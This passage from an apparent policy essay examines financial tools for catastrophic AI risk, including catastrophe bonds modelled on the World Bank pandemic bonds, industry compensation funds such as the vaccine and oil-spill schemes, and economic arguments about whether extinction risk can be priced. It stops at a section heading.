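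The pandemic bonds paid investors less than twice the expected losses on top of LIBOR. Demand was so strong that the Bank could offer lower coupons than it had first planned. By comparison, Reti and Weil expect AI developers to pay five to seven times the expected loss.

The prospectus ran to 386 pages. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the main conditions for a coronavirus payout:

- at least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began
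- there had been at least 250 cases, and at least 250 deaths in countries eligible to borrow from the Bank
- at least two countries had each had 20 or more deaths
- more than 20% of the reported cases were confirmed
- cases in the eligible countries were growing exponentially

All the conditions had to hold at once.

### No payout for Ebola, a late one for Covid-19

In 2018 another Ebola outbreak began in the Democratic Republic of Congo and eventually killed almost 2,300 people. Under the terms that Artemis reported, Class B investors would lose 30% of their money if deaths passed 250, 60% if they passed 750 and everything at 2,500. Based on deaths alone, the bonds and swaps would have paid $90 million. They paid nothing, because the terms also required 20 deaths in a second country and neighboring Uganda recorded only a few. The Bank instead sent $50 million from a separate pool of donors'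 money, which a committee could spend without waiting for a trigger.

For the purposes of the bonds, the Covid-19 outbreak began on December 31, 2019. By early March, some traders were offering only 5 cents on the dollar for Class B bonds. However, the growth test was negative when the modeling firm AIR Worldwide first ran it in April. Artemis suggests that this may have been because case numbers were falling in China, which counted as an eligible country.

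In its second report, dated April 16, AIR found that all the conditions had been met on March 31. By April 16, five weeks had passed since WHO declared a pandemic, and almost 150,000 people had died. Class B investors lost everything and Class A investors lost a sixth of their money, for a total payout of $195.84 million. The last of it reached the facility on May 15, according to the World Bank's *Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility*, more than 19 weeks after the official start of the outbreak. The Bank divided the payout among 64 countries.

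The payout might easily have come later or not at all. Meenan points out in *The future of pandemic financing* that a slightly different pattern of reported cases could have failed the growth test.

### Critics and defenders

Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, argued that the triggers had to be late and complicated because investors wanted a low chance of losing their money. Meenan doubts that investors asked for the growth test, since it made the bond harder to understand and might have led them to charge more. But the test also made a payout less likely, which lowers the premium for a given amount of cover.

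Other critics thought the Bank didn't need the cover. Former US Treasury Secretary Lawrence Summers compared it to insuring a toaster, according to Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped* (2020). The Center for Global Development calculated that the Bank was paying about $36 million a year to insure against a $430 million loss, although its total payments to countries had changed by more than $430 million in eight of the previous nine years. The Bank planned to spend $160 billion on its response to Covid-19, about 800 times what the bonds and swaps paid out.

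Defenders replied that borrowing is cheap only while lenders are willing to lend. Artemis' *World Bank shelves plan for PEF 2.0 & further pandemic cat bonds* quotes the analyst Morton Lane, who noted that Covid-19 had almost shut down the bond markets. The Bank still raised money in 2020, but it might not be able to in a worse disaster. The alternative, the Bank's usual crisis fund, was also slow. It had taken an average of 398 days to deliver its first dollar, according to the Centre for Disaster Protection's *Now is not the time for the World Bank to step back*.

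Donors paid $107.2 million in premiums, and the facility received $195.84 million. This gain does not show that the cover was good value, because a pandemic happened to strike within three years. Tacheva, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *The devil's in the detail*, cite an estimate that the cover cost $39 million a year, including fees, for an expected payout of $20 million.

In 2020 the Bank dropped its plans for a second issue, and it closed the facility in April 2021. It still arranges catastrophe bonds for natural disasters, including one for Jamaica that the World Bank (2026) announced in May.

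### Writing a trigger for an AI disaster

The Ebola epidemic that inspired the pandemic bond had spread through several countries, and the bond's terms required a similar spread. A later outbreak killed thousands of people but did not meet those terms because almost all the deaths were in one country. AI developers and investors would probably also base their triggers on incidents they had already seen. For example, a trigger based on AI systems breaking into computer networks would not release any money if a terrorist used a model to design a virus.

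Evidence of an AI incident would be harder to get than evidence of an earthquake, whose magnitude anyone with a seismometer can measure. Much of it would be in the developer's own records, and the developer might miss it. Anthropic took eleven months to notice a gap in one of its classifiers. A developer that stood to receive the payout would have a reason to report a trigger, but the report could also help victims sue for much more than the payout.

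Some critics of the pandemic bond wanted simpler triggers that paid out early and often. Devex's *Now is not the time for the World Bank to step back* accepts that this would cost more. For AI, the extra cost could be large. If a bond also paid out a fifth of its collateral after a near miss, and the chance of a near miss was 10% a year, the expected loss would rise by 2 percentage points. With a risk multiple of 5, the coupon would double from 12% to 24%.

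The harm from delay depends on what the money is for. The pandemic bond was meant to help contain outbreaks, so a payout after four months was much less useful. Money to compensate the victims of an AI disaster would still be useful after four months, but money to restore a power grid would be needed within days. Reti and Weil's two-stage trigger would suit compensation better than emergency repairs, because the collateral would stay frozen until a court ruled. Investors would probably demand a higher coupon for having their money locked up for years.

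### Cover that a rich developer does not need

Summers's objection applies even more strongly to the richest AI developers. A $100 million bond would equal less than 0.1% of the $131 billion Anthropic has on hand. At a 12% coupon, the company would pay $12 million a year to avoid an expected loss of $2 million. Keeping $100 million in reserve would be much cheaper.

A government might still require the bond to put a price on risk. But a risk charge based on the same safety index could give developers the same incentive, and the $12 million would go to the public instead of investors. The best argument for the bond is that investors lose money if the index is too lenient, so they have a reason to check it. Weil makes a similar case for preferring insurers to auditors.

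Lane's argument is also stronger for AI developers than it was for the World Bank. Governments back the Bank, and it could borrow during the pandemic. A developer that had just caused a disaster, especially a smaller one, might be unable to borrow, so collateral set aside in advance could be the only money victims were sure to receive.

### When the bond and the stock market fall together

Investors like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes rarely affect the stock market. When Covid-19 hit, holders of the pandemic bonds lost money on them while their other investments were also falling. A manager at Plenum Investments, which had bought some of the bonds, told Insurance Journal that the firm would probably have bought a new series if the series had excluded Covid-19.

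An AI disaster would probably also make AI shares fall sharply. Suppose a pension fund held $1 billion of AI shares and $10 million of AI catastrophe bonds. A disaster that wiped out the bonds and cut the shares by 30% would cost the fund $310 million. The fund would therefore want a higher coupon than on a hurricane bond with the same chance of loss.

Reti and Weil suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. This could work for an individual fund, but it would not reduce investors' total losses, because somebody has to take the other side of the bet. Investors would also want a higher coupon to cover the cost of the bet.

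### What unsold bonds would reveal

Reti and Weil argue that if AI bonds failed to sell at plausible prices, it could mean the danger is greater than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors could also decline to buy because they feared losing money in a market crash, did not understand the trigger or distrusted the safety index.

By early September, insurers had sold no new cyber catastrophe bonds in 2026 under the US rule for private sales to large investors. *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* (Evans, 2026) attributes this to general conditions in the insurance market, not to fear of cyberattacks. *Existing cyber cat bonds structured to withstand Claude Mythos turbulence* (Willard, 2026) reports that in July the investment manager Man Group was confident existing cyber bonds could withstand the disruption from Claude Mythos, Anthropic's model for cybersecurity.

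There might also be no bonds because developers did not want the cover. Before Covid-19, insurers in rich countries offered businesses pandemic cover, but hardly anyone bought it, according to the Centre for Disaster Protection's *The future of pandemic financing*. Strong demand for bonds does not prove safety either, since investors rushed to buy the World Bank's bonds less than three years before a pandemic.

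Even if AI bonds sold, their price would not directly measure the risk. Under Reti and Weil's formula, a 12% coupon could mean either an expected loss of 2% and a multiple of 5, or an expected loss of 4% and a multiple of 2.

Comparing the coupons on different developers' bonds would be more useful. If two developers sold bonds with the same terms on the same day, most of the premium for uncertainty and market crashes would be common to both. Coupons of 10% and 14% would then suggest that investors thought the second developer was about 40% more likely to cause a payout. A government could use these ratios to help divide a risk charge among developers.

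However, the ratios would mainly reflect smaller disasters. Investors can lose only their collateral, so they would lose the same amount in a $1 billion disaster as in a $1 trillion one. They would therefore have no reason to charge more for a model that made the larger disaster possible.

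## Industry-funded compensation funds

A compensation fund raises money through a compulsory levy on the industry that creates the danger, whereas catastrophe bonds raise it from investors. The fund pays victims without making them prove that anybody was at fault. In exchange, the law often limits their right to sue.

An industry-funded compensation fund can pay victims even when no company is liable, whereas insurance covers what one company owes, at a price based on that company's risk. A fund's levy only has to raise enough money to pay claims, so it need not depend on each company's risk. A government could charge safer companies a lower levy, but the best-known funds, for vaccine injuries and oil spills, do not.

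Few people harmed by AI receive any money today. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), a study of roughly 1,060 AI incidents, found compensation in 65 of them. A compensation fund may also spend less on administration than the liability system, where administration takes at least as much money as victims receive. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites an estimate that 85% of the money in the US vaccine injury compensation program reaches victims.

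### The US vaccine injury program

Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986. According to the website PolicyRisk, each dose of a covered vaccine carries a 75-cent tax, and the law protects manufacturers from liability. People who think a vaccine injured them file a petition with a federal court. The program covers medical expenses, lost earnings and legal fees, plus up to $250,000 for pain and suffering or $250,000 for a death.

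Claimants in the US vaccine injury compensation program do not have to prove that anyone was at fault, but causation still matters. The official Vaccine Injury Table lists the injuries that the court will presume a vaccine caused. If an injury meets the Table's conditions, the claimant wins unless the government proves that something else probably caused it. For any other injury, the claimant must show that the vaccine probably caused it or made it much worse.

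HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026), a report by the federal agency that runs the program, records about 30,100 petitions from 1988 to August 2026. The program had decided 26,670 of them and compensated almost exactly half, at a total cost of about $5.6 billion. The compensated share was higher, at 74%, among decided petitions filed from 2006 to 2024.

About 60% of awards come from settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury. Even so, a decision takes two to three years on average. Lawyers received 31% of the fund's payments in the 2025 fiscal year, compared with about 11% since the program began, so the 85% estimate is probably too favorable to the program as it now works.

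The tax gives manufacturers no reason to make vaccines safer. Between 2006 and 2024, the program compensated about 3 people for every million doses of flu vaccine and 0.4 for every million doses of hepatitis A vaccine, but both vaccines carry the same tax of 75 cents a dose. These figures are only a rough guide to danger, because many cases end in settlements. A manufacturer that halved the injuries from its vaccine would still owe the same tax, and it would save little in damages because the law shields it from lawsuits. The incentive to improve safety has to come from drug regulators and the manufacturer's concern for its reputation.

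People injured by Covid-19 vaccines have to use a separate program for emergency medicines, which does not pay for pain and suffering or for lawyers. HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) shows that the program had received 14,760 claims by June 2026 and decided 8,004. Of those decided, it found 149 eligible (less than 2%) and had paid 90. Claimants do not have to prove fault in either program, so dropping that requirement does not guarantee that victims will get paid.

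### The US oil spill fund

After the Exxon Valdez tanker spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska in 1989, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act. It makes polluters pay for cleanup and damage up to a legal limit, but the limit does not apply if they were grossly negligent or broke a federal safety rule. A trust fund pays for emergency work and for claims that the polluter does not cover. It can also reimburse a polluter whose costs exceed the limit.

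Most of the fund's money has come from a tax on oil, which began at 5 cents a barrel in 1990 and rose to 9 cents in 2017. Refineries and importers paid it, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Oil Pollution Act (OPA) Frequently Asked Questions*. The Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025) records that Congress let the tax lapse from 1995 to 2006 and again in 2019. It expired again at the end of 2025, according to the IRS's *Section 4611 Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Financing Rate Expiration* (2026). The fund held $9.6 billion in late 2024, and its interest exceeded its recent spending.

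That balance would still be small next to the cost of the worst spill. In 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig released more than 100 million gallons of oil into the Gulf of Mexico, and BP and other companies paid about $67 billion. The fund can now spend at most $1.5 billion on one spill, about 2% of that amount. At the time of the spill, the Act limited damages from an offshore rig to $75 million, but BP waived this limit. The victims received so much because BP was liable and could afford to pay. If a small company had caused the same spill, most of the damage would have gone uncompensated.

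A refinery pays the same tax whether its oil comes from a careful driller or a reckless one, so any deterrence has to come from the polluter's own liability. The fund can bill polluters for what it spends, but the Coast Guard collects only about $7–14 million a year this way. The Coast Guard cannot identify the source or a responsible party in nearly half of spills, and it generally cannot recover costs above the polluter's liability limit.

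### The international oil spill funds

Most other coastal countries belong to a system of treaties that covers spills from tankers. A tanker's owner is liable regardless of fault, with a few exceptions such as acts of war, and must carry insurance if the ship holds more than 2,000 tonnes of oil. The limit on the owner's liability depends on the size of the ship. Victims can recover more than this from the owner only by proving that the owner caused the damage intentionally, or recklessly and knowing that damage was likely. Two international funds pay for damage above the limit. The table uses figures from the IOPC Funds' *Explanatory Note* (2025).

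| Who pays | Member countries | Total available for one spill, including the rows above |
|---|---|---|
| Shipowner and its insurer | 145 | $6 million to $119 million |
| 1992 Fund | 122 | $270 million |
| Supplementary Fund | 33 | $997 million |

Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year finance both funds through a levy on each tonne. After a large spill, the 1992 Fund sets the rate by dividing the money it needs by the total tonnes these companies received in the year before the spill. The latest levy for a 2024 spill from the ship Marine Honour totals £15 million, or about a penny per tonne (IOPC Funds, 2025), so a company that received 10 million tonnes in 2023 owes about £104,000.

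Collecting money after the event avoids building up a large balance, and the fund returns what it does not use. It collected £118 million for the Erika spill of 1999 and later returned £51 million. But the method works only if the companies still exist when they have to pay. Contributors had until March 2024 to pay the first levy for the Bow Jubail spill of 2018.

The levy depends only on how much oil a company receives, so hiring safer ships does not reduce it. Shipowners, who control the ships, have partly corrected this by taking on some of the cost through two voluntary agreements. Owners of small tankers repay the 1992 Fund up to about $27 million per spill, and tanker owners repay half of anything the Supplementary Fund pays, though that fund has never had to pay a claim.

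### Who would pay for an AI fund

A government could finance an AI fund with one of the taxes Ramzanali lists, such as a tax on AI companies' revenue, tokens or chips. The levy should match the harms the fund covers. The American oil tax did not fully do this, because in 2011 the tax authorities decided that crude from oil sands was exempt, although the fund still pays to clean up spills of it. A levy on AI sales would similarly miss models that developers give away or use only internally.

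Suppose four developers each earn $50 billion a year, and the government wants to collect $20 billion over ten years. A flat levy of 1% of revenue would cost each developer $500 million a year, however dangerous its models were. If auditors instead sorted developers into three safety grades and charged 0.5%, 1% or 1.5%, moving from the worst grade to the best would save a developer $500 million a year. That would pay for the $200 million safeguard in Weil's earlier example, if adopting it were enough to raise the developer's grade.

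Even a graded levy would usually charge less than the harm developers are expected to cause, because funds cap their payouts. The vaccine program pays $250,000 for a death, a fortieth of the $10 million that regulators use to value a life. A levy that exactly covered such payouts would give developers only a fortieth of the right incentive to prevent deaths.

### Harm involving several models

An attacker might use one company's model to find a weakness in a hospital's network and another company's model to write the malicious code. In court, the hospital might have to show how much each model contributed. A fund could pay once the hospital showed that any covered model had contributed substantially, and work out the developers' shares later. The American oil fund similarly pays for cleanup when nobody knows who spilled the oil.

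*Acting with AI* (2026) suggests that insurers could set premiums using records of what users and AI agents did. A fund could use the same records to divide the cost of compensation among developers. But if an attacker runs a model with published weights on a private computer, the model's developer has no record of what happened.

Deciding whether AI caused the harm at all is harder. Suppose criminals would carry out 100 major cyberattacks a year without AI, but carry out 130 with it and use a model in every one. AI is responsible for 30 of the attacks, or 23%, but nobody can tell which 30. No victim could show that AI more likely than not caused their loss, so the victims of all 130 attacks might lose in court. A presumption of causation like the one in the Vaccine Injury Table would compensate them all, and make developers pay for 100 attacks that would have happened anyway.

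The fund could pay every victim 23% of their loss, which would make the total bill correct. This would suit frequent crimes better than catastrophes, because nobody can estimate a normal rate for events that have never happened. For a biological attack, a list of presumptions would make more sense, and could include any attack in which investigators found that the attacker had received detailed help from a frontier model.

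### The payout cap and careless developers

A $20 billion fund could cover only 2% of the losses from a $1 trillion disaster, so it would need rules about whom to pay first. If it paid $250,000 for each death and nothing else, it could cover 80,000 deaths. Paying businesses for lost sales on the same terms as injured people could use up the money before the number of victims was known.

After paying victims, the fund should be able to recover the money from a developer that was careless. This restores the incentive to be careful, which a flat levy lacks, and victims do not have to wait for the lawsuit. Recovery should also work better for frontier AI than for oil, because there are few developers and investigators can often identify the model involved. But the victims' claims must come before the fund's. If a developer with $131 billion caused a $1 trillion disaster, the victims could receive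 $20 billion from the fund and $131 billion from the developer. If the fund took back its $20 billion first, they would receive only $131 billion in total, the same as without a fund.

### Proposals for AI compensation funds

Most proposals for AI funds are still outlines. In *Building an AI Superfund*, Frazier (2024) suggested modeling a fund on Vermont's law for recovering the costs of climate change. In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, Haykel (2025) compared three ways to deal with harm from AI agents: ordinary liability (the stick), immunity for companies that accept measures such as outside audits (the carrot), and no-fault compensation (the net).

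*When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) gives the most detailed design. It proposes separate pools for finance, health care and human resources, modelled on the mutual insurance clubs that cover more than 90% of the world's shipping. Companies would have to join if they used AI heavily enough, for instance to make more than 10,000 employment decisions a year. Their contributions would depend on how many people their systems affected and on safety practices such as audits and human oversight. Victims would claim from the pool without proving fault, and the pool would then recover its costs from members that had been negligent or broken its rules.

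Each pool would pay the first $50 million of a claim, all the pools together would cover losses up to $500 million, and reinsurers would cover the rest. These amounts suit claims over a biased hiring system or a faulty medical tool, but they would cover little of the damage from a catastrophe. The pools also group companies by how they use AI, so a frontier developer's riskiest internal work might not fall under any of them.

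*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) considers harm that crosses borders. During the Covid-19 pandemic, international agencies ran a no-fault program for vaccine injuries that could pay people even in war zones and in countries with weak courts. An AI fund could do the same, but governments would have to agree on who contributes. International agreements can leave gaps, as they did for nuclear power. Until the late 1980s, two separate treaties covered nuclear accidents, and an accident in a member country of one did not automatically create liability for damage in a member country of the other. The oil treaties avoid part of this problem by paying for damage in any member country, whatever flag the ship flies.

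### A fund alongside liability

Tran objects mainly to government-financed funds. Vaccines protect even people who never take them, so the public has a reason to share the cost of vaccine injuries. Commercial AI does not clearly provide a similar benefit, and a public fund could leave taxpayers with the losses while developers kept the profits. An industry levy avoids most of this problem, as long as the government does not promise to refill the fund if it runs out.

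Copying the vaccine program's protection from lawsuits would be dangerous. If a flat levy replaced a developer's liability, the developer would no longer expect to pay the $262 million in the earlier example, and reducing the risk would save it no money. Shared residual liability, which Trout and colleagues also suggest, avoids this problem because it keeps the responsible company liable.

A fund that works alongside liability can compensate victims when the developer is bankrupt, when nobody can identify the model that caused the harm, or when a court would take years to decide. In a $100 billion disaster, for example, the fund could pay out $20 billion within months while victims sued the developer for the remaining $80 billion. If the developer had $131 billion, the fund could then recover its $20 billion, and the developer would pay for all the harm.

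## Whether human extinction can be priced at all

The $3.4 billion charge per risk unit treats human extinction as a loss with a price. One objection is that extinction cannot have a price, because a price needs five things:

1. somebody who can pay after the loss
2. somebody who can receive the payment
3. a loss of finite size
4. a probability that people can know
5. the consent of those at risk

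Extinction seems to fail on every count. But the instruments in the earlier sections do not all depend on the same premises.

| Instrument | Needs people alive afterwards to pay and be paid? | Needs a finite value for extinction? | Needs a probability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk charge | No | Yes, unless a risk limit determines the rate | Yes, to calculate the bill |
| Risk permits | No | No | Yes, to count the permits |
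| Damages after the disaster | Yes | Yes | Only the developer needs one |
| Punitive damages for near misses | No | Yes | Yes, the jury must estimate it |
| Compulsory insurance | Yes | No, the policy has a limit | Yes, to set the premium |
| Catastrophe bonds | Yes | No, investors can lose only their collateral | Yes, to set the coupon |
| Compensation fund | Yes | No, the fund caps its payouts | No, if the levy is flat |

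None of them asks each person at risk for consent.

### Uninsurable but not unpriceable

Given the first two premises, no instrument that pays out after the catastrophe can price extinction risk, even if insurance is compulsory. Suppose a developer had to buy a policy that promised $1 trillion if humanity died out. The insurer would never pay a claim, so competition would push the premium down to administrative costs, and a developer creating 1,000 risk units would pay no more than one creating a single unit. Bondholders would also have no reason to demand a higher coupon for extinction risk, since they would not be alive to spend their collateral.

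Extinction is uninsurable because nobody would be left to collect a payout, but that alone does not make it impossible to price. A developer pays a risk charge before any extinction occurs, so the charge can still deter it from taking the risk. The same is true of permits and of punitive damages for near misses. The other three premises are stronger objections to payments made in advance.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

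The best-known argument that a catastrophe can have no finite price comes from climate economics. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asked how much people today should give up to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in the future. If consumption is 1 today and *C* in the future, the answer is

*M = β × E[C^(−η)]*

where *β* discounts the future, *η* measures aversion to risk, and *E* is the average over all possible futures. Extra consumption is worth more to poorer people. With *η* = 2, a unit is worth 100 times as much after consumption has fallen to a tenth of today's level.

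If consumption growth follows a bell curve of known width, *M* is finite, because as collapses get larger, their probability falls faster than the value of an extra unit of consumption rises. But economists have to estimate the width from limited data. Allowing for errors in that estimate turns the bell curve into a distribution with "fat tails", in which extreme outcomes are much more likely.

Suppose consumption falls by a factor of *e^y*. For large *y*, the probability of such a fall shrinks roughly like 1/*y^(n+k)*, where *n* is the number of observations and *k* reflects prior knowledge. The value of an extra unit of consumption grows like *e^(ηy)*. Exponential growth eventually overtakes any power of *y*, so *M* is infinite for any finite number of observations.

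Weitzman then removes the infinity by assuming that people die if consumption falls below some minimum. The minimum depends on *λ*, the value of survival as a multiple of current consumption. With *η* = 2, it is 1/(1 + *λ*) of today's consumption. Studies of individual lives suggest that *λ* is roughly 100, which puts the minimum at about 1%. If *λ* is 1,000, it is about 0.1%. The price is now finite, but it rises without limit as *λ* rises, a result known as the dismal theorem, and nobody knows the right *λ* for a whole civilization.

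Weitzman's numerical example sets *λ* at 1,000, which makes life at today's consumption worth 1,000 in the model's units. A 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life therefore lowers expected welfare by 5. Losing five-sixths of consumption would lower welfare by the same amount, so people would give up about 83% of their consumption to avoid the risk.

The same model gives a manageable price for a much smaller risk. One risk unit costs *λ* millionths of consumption. Jones valued an average American's remaining life at about 180 years of consumption, and a *λ* of about 180 gives the $3.4 billion charge. A *λ* of 1,000 would raise it to about $19 billion. The theorem therefore does not prove that the charge must be infinite, but it does show that the charge depends heavily on *λ*, which no wage study can supply.

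Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among about half a dozen dangers that might be as bad as climate change, but considered climate change more worrying, partly on intuition. Astronomers know a lot about asteroid orbits and past impacts, and natural selection has already tested countless genetic mutations, which makes a disaster from modified crops less plausible. It is harder to find such reassurance about AI, because there is no record of earlier encounters with machines more capable than people, and no known law limits the damage they could do.

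### Replies to the theorem

The economist William Nordhaus thinks the theorem depends on special assumptions. His *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) uses a simpler model in which the probability of consumption near a very low level *c* is proportional to *c^k*. The expected loss is finite if *k* + 2 is greater than *α*, which measures risk aversion. For example, it is finite with *k* = 1.5 and *α* = 2.5, but infinite with *k* = 1 and *α* = 3.5. The tails are fat in both cases, so fat tails alone do not make the expected loss infinite.

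Nordhaus also objects to assuming that the loss becomes infinite as consumption approaches zero. If the world could deflect an asteroid for $10 trillion, this assumption would imply that it should spend the money even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000. In practice, societies accept tiny risks of ruin when removing them would cost too much.

Nordhaus also points out that Weitzman's model contains no policy to choose. If nothing could prevent the very worst outcomes, they would make expected losses enormous without affecting what a government should do. This matters for a risk charge, which should reflect how much a developer's choices change the danger. He looked at past collapses in consumption as well, and found that their distribution was not fat-tailed enough for Weitzman's theorem to apply. That evidence is less reassuring about AI, because economic history contains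 no comparable event.

Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, assesses these and other criticisms. Some economists had pointed out that an infinite price for the first guaranteed unit of future consumption does not imply an infinite total, because further units are worth much less once people are guaranteed something to live on. Millner replies that climate policy cannot guarantee anything, and shows that the infinity can return when a policy's results are uncertain. AI safety measures cannot offer a guarantee either.

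Millner accepts the objection to infinite losses and shows that other standard ways of modeling risk aversion give finite answers even for fat-tailed risks. But someone still has to decide how bad a catastrophe is for society. Even if every individual would pay only a limited amount to avoid it, some methods of combining their preferences let a tiny, extremely risk-averse minority determine the result. Millner adds that the usual models are poorly suited to disasters that change the size of the population.

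In a later reply to critics, Weitzman (2011) said he was more committed to the basic ideas about fat tails than to the technicalities. The same emphasis seems right for AI. A legislature can choose a finite value for extinction, but it should not present that value as a measurement.

### Setting the price from a risk limit

A government can also set a price without valuing the loss. Under target-consistent pricing, it first chooses how much of the harmful activity to allow and then estimates what price would limit the activity to that amount. The $80 million price in the two-developer example came from this method.

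Britain has valued carbon emissions this way since 2009. According to the UK government's *Valuation of greenhouse gas emissions* (2021), officials work out how far emissions must fall to meet the country's targets, then value carbon at the cost of removing the last tonne. They prefer this to estimating climate damage because it is more transparent and relies less on uncertain estimates. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Carbon valuation* (2025) gives a central value of £273 per tonne for 2025, rising to £398 by 2050, plus or minus 50%.

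Estimates of the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide range from below zero to more than $2,000. *Net Zero Carbon Prices* (Kaufman, Barron and colleagues, 2020) proposes four steps for setting a carbon price in the United States: choose a date for reaching net zero emissions, choose a path to it, estimate the price that would keep emissions on that path over the next few years, and update all of this regularly. Its prices for 2025 were $32, $52 and $93 a ton for target dates of 2060, 2050 and 2040.

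In a forum post, *Is there any research on internalizing x-risks or global catastrophic risks*, Ramiro (2022) wondered whether something similar could work for existential risks. It would avoid the dismal theorem, because the price would not depend on the value of humanity. But the government would need to know what safety costs, and even the cost of cutting carbon is uncertain. For 2040, the British government's model gave £576 a tonne, while the median of the international models was £326. For AI, the estimates discussed earlier ranged from $80 million to $8 billion for each one-in-a-million reduction in risk.

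The government could correct the price as it learned how developers responded, but reviews every five years, as in Britain, would be far too slow for AI. It would still have to measure each developer's risk and justify the limit. Stern and Stiglitz told The Intercept that "we cannot pretend" to know the probabilities of extreme climate risks. A limit chosen without knowing the probabilities may be too loose, which would make the price too low.

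### What markets can reveal

Bets often show how likely people think an event is, but a bet that pays out after human extinction can't, because nobody would be alive to collect. Paying forecasters afterwards has the same flaw. Even someone certain that humanity would die out by 2040 would not pay a dollar for a contract that paid $100 if it did, so the price would be near zero whatever the true probability.

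A loan avoids this problem because the borrower gets the money now. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that expecting AI to transform the world soon should raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them rich or to kill them, so borrowers must offer higher rates to attract savings.

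In an earlier forum post on the same argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was far off or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would arrive.

Interest rates are much less useful for setting a risk charge. In the simplest model, the real rate is

*r = ρ + h + ηg*

where *ρ* is impatience, *h* the yearly chance of extinction and *g* the growth rate. A budget of 10 risk units would add 0.001 percentage points to the rate, and even the 5,300 units implied by Hinton's lower figure would add only about half a point. If *η* is 1 and AI raises growth from 2% to 30%, the rate rises by 28 points. Nobody could find the effect of extinction risk in a change that large, let alone one developer's share of it.

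The link between AI and interest rates may also be weaker than the formula implies. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". And people who fear extinction may keep saving, because their savings will matter if they survive.

### Apocalypse insurance

Even a correct price might be unfair to the people at risk if they never agreed to it. In *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares (2023) argues that before developers take a risk, they should directly pay everyone whose life it endangers. Soares treats this as a trade. An airline that flies over a house slightly endangers the people inside, and in principle it could pay them enough to make them glad to accept the danger. Soares considers taking such a risk without being able to pay for it a form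 of theft.

At $10 per person for each risk unit, a developer creating 5 units a year would owe every American $50 annually, or $17 billion. Paying everyone on Earth the same amount would take about $410 billion a year. People in poor countries might accept less, but a price that depends on their poverty is harder to defend when the payment is supposed to secure their consent.

One reader of *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI* calculated that AI companies would owe about $100 billion a year, or about $2 billion per risk unit, using the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate and valuing the world at 20 years of its output. The reader acknowledged that this left out the value of human life. The reader also pointed out that a company planning to keep 10% of the wealth a superintelligent AI created could offer to keep only 9% and call the difference its payment. The offer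 might be worth far more than $100 billion on paper, while the company went on taking the same risk.

Another reader pointed out that some people would refuse any sum. A person with little money might accept a substantial risk of death for $1 million, but someone with $50 million might not accept it at any price. If everyone had to agree, one such person could block the project.

Soares accepted that the proposal was underspecified, and had presented it as a principle rather than a workable policy. In practice, Soares wants states to enforce a worldwide halt to AI development, because no other existing institution could make developers pay or stop.

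### Consent and payment to a treasury

An ordinary risk charge is more open to the moral objection than Soares's scheme, because the money goes to the government. A construction worker who accepts extra pay for a dangerous job knows about the danger, receives the money and can quit. A farmer in Kenya exposed to extinction risk from an American AI model has not agreed to that risk. If the developer pays $3.4 billion to the US Treasury, the farmer receives none of it. The farmer also has no vote on the rate and cannot move out of danger.

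The value of a statistical life comes from bargains like the worker's, so applying it to the farmer uses a price the farmer never agreed to. Paying the government does not give a developer the right to risk everyone's death, just as a burglar would still be robbing people if he paid a tax on every burglary, even one equal to the value of the stolen goods.

Requiring everyone's consent would rule out far more than AI, including the airline in Soares's example. Societies usually let legislatures accept small risks on everyone's behalf. This is a reasonable answer for an American voter, but much less so for the farmer or for children, who cannot vote. Sharing the revenue with other countries would compensate some of these people, but they still would not have consented.

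The objection is right that payment alone does not make a risk acceptable, but it is a weaker argument against charging at all. If the law already lets a developer create 5 risk units for free, charging for them takes no protection away from the farmer and gives the developer a reason to create fewer.

### When a fine becomes permission

A charge could still make things worse if developers came to see it as permission. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) counted how often parents collected their children late from ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centers introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child collected at least ten minutes late. The other four had no fine. The six centers dropped the fine after 12 weeks, and the count continued for another four.

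| Average late arrivals per center per week | Weeks 1–4 (no fine) | Weeks 5–16 (fine in six centers) | Weeks 17–20 (no fine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centers that introduced the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centers that did not | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late arrivals doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had been unsure what the center would do if they were late too often, and that it might even have expelled the child. The fine led them to believe that paying a small sum was the worst that could happen, and removing it did not bring back the uncertainty.

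The Haifa result may not hold everywhere, because a survey with a similar scenario conflicts with it. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues found that fines reduced how often people in an online survey expected to be late, though people may not act as they predict.

Gneezy and Rustichini thought that a very large fine would probably stop parents from coming late. A $3.4 billion charge is far larger than the experiment's $2.70 fine, so a small, symbolic charge on AI risk is the greater danger. A developer that now fears a reckless decision would lose it its license or reputation might conclude that it only has to pay the bill. A law could reduce this danger by stating that payment does not protect a developer from being shut down. The experiment also suggests that repealing a badly designed charge might not restore the caution it displaced.

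### Prohibition above a limit

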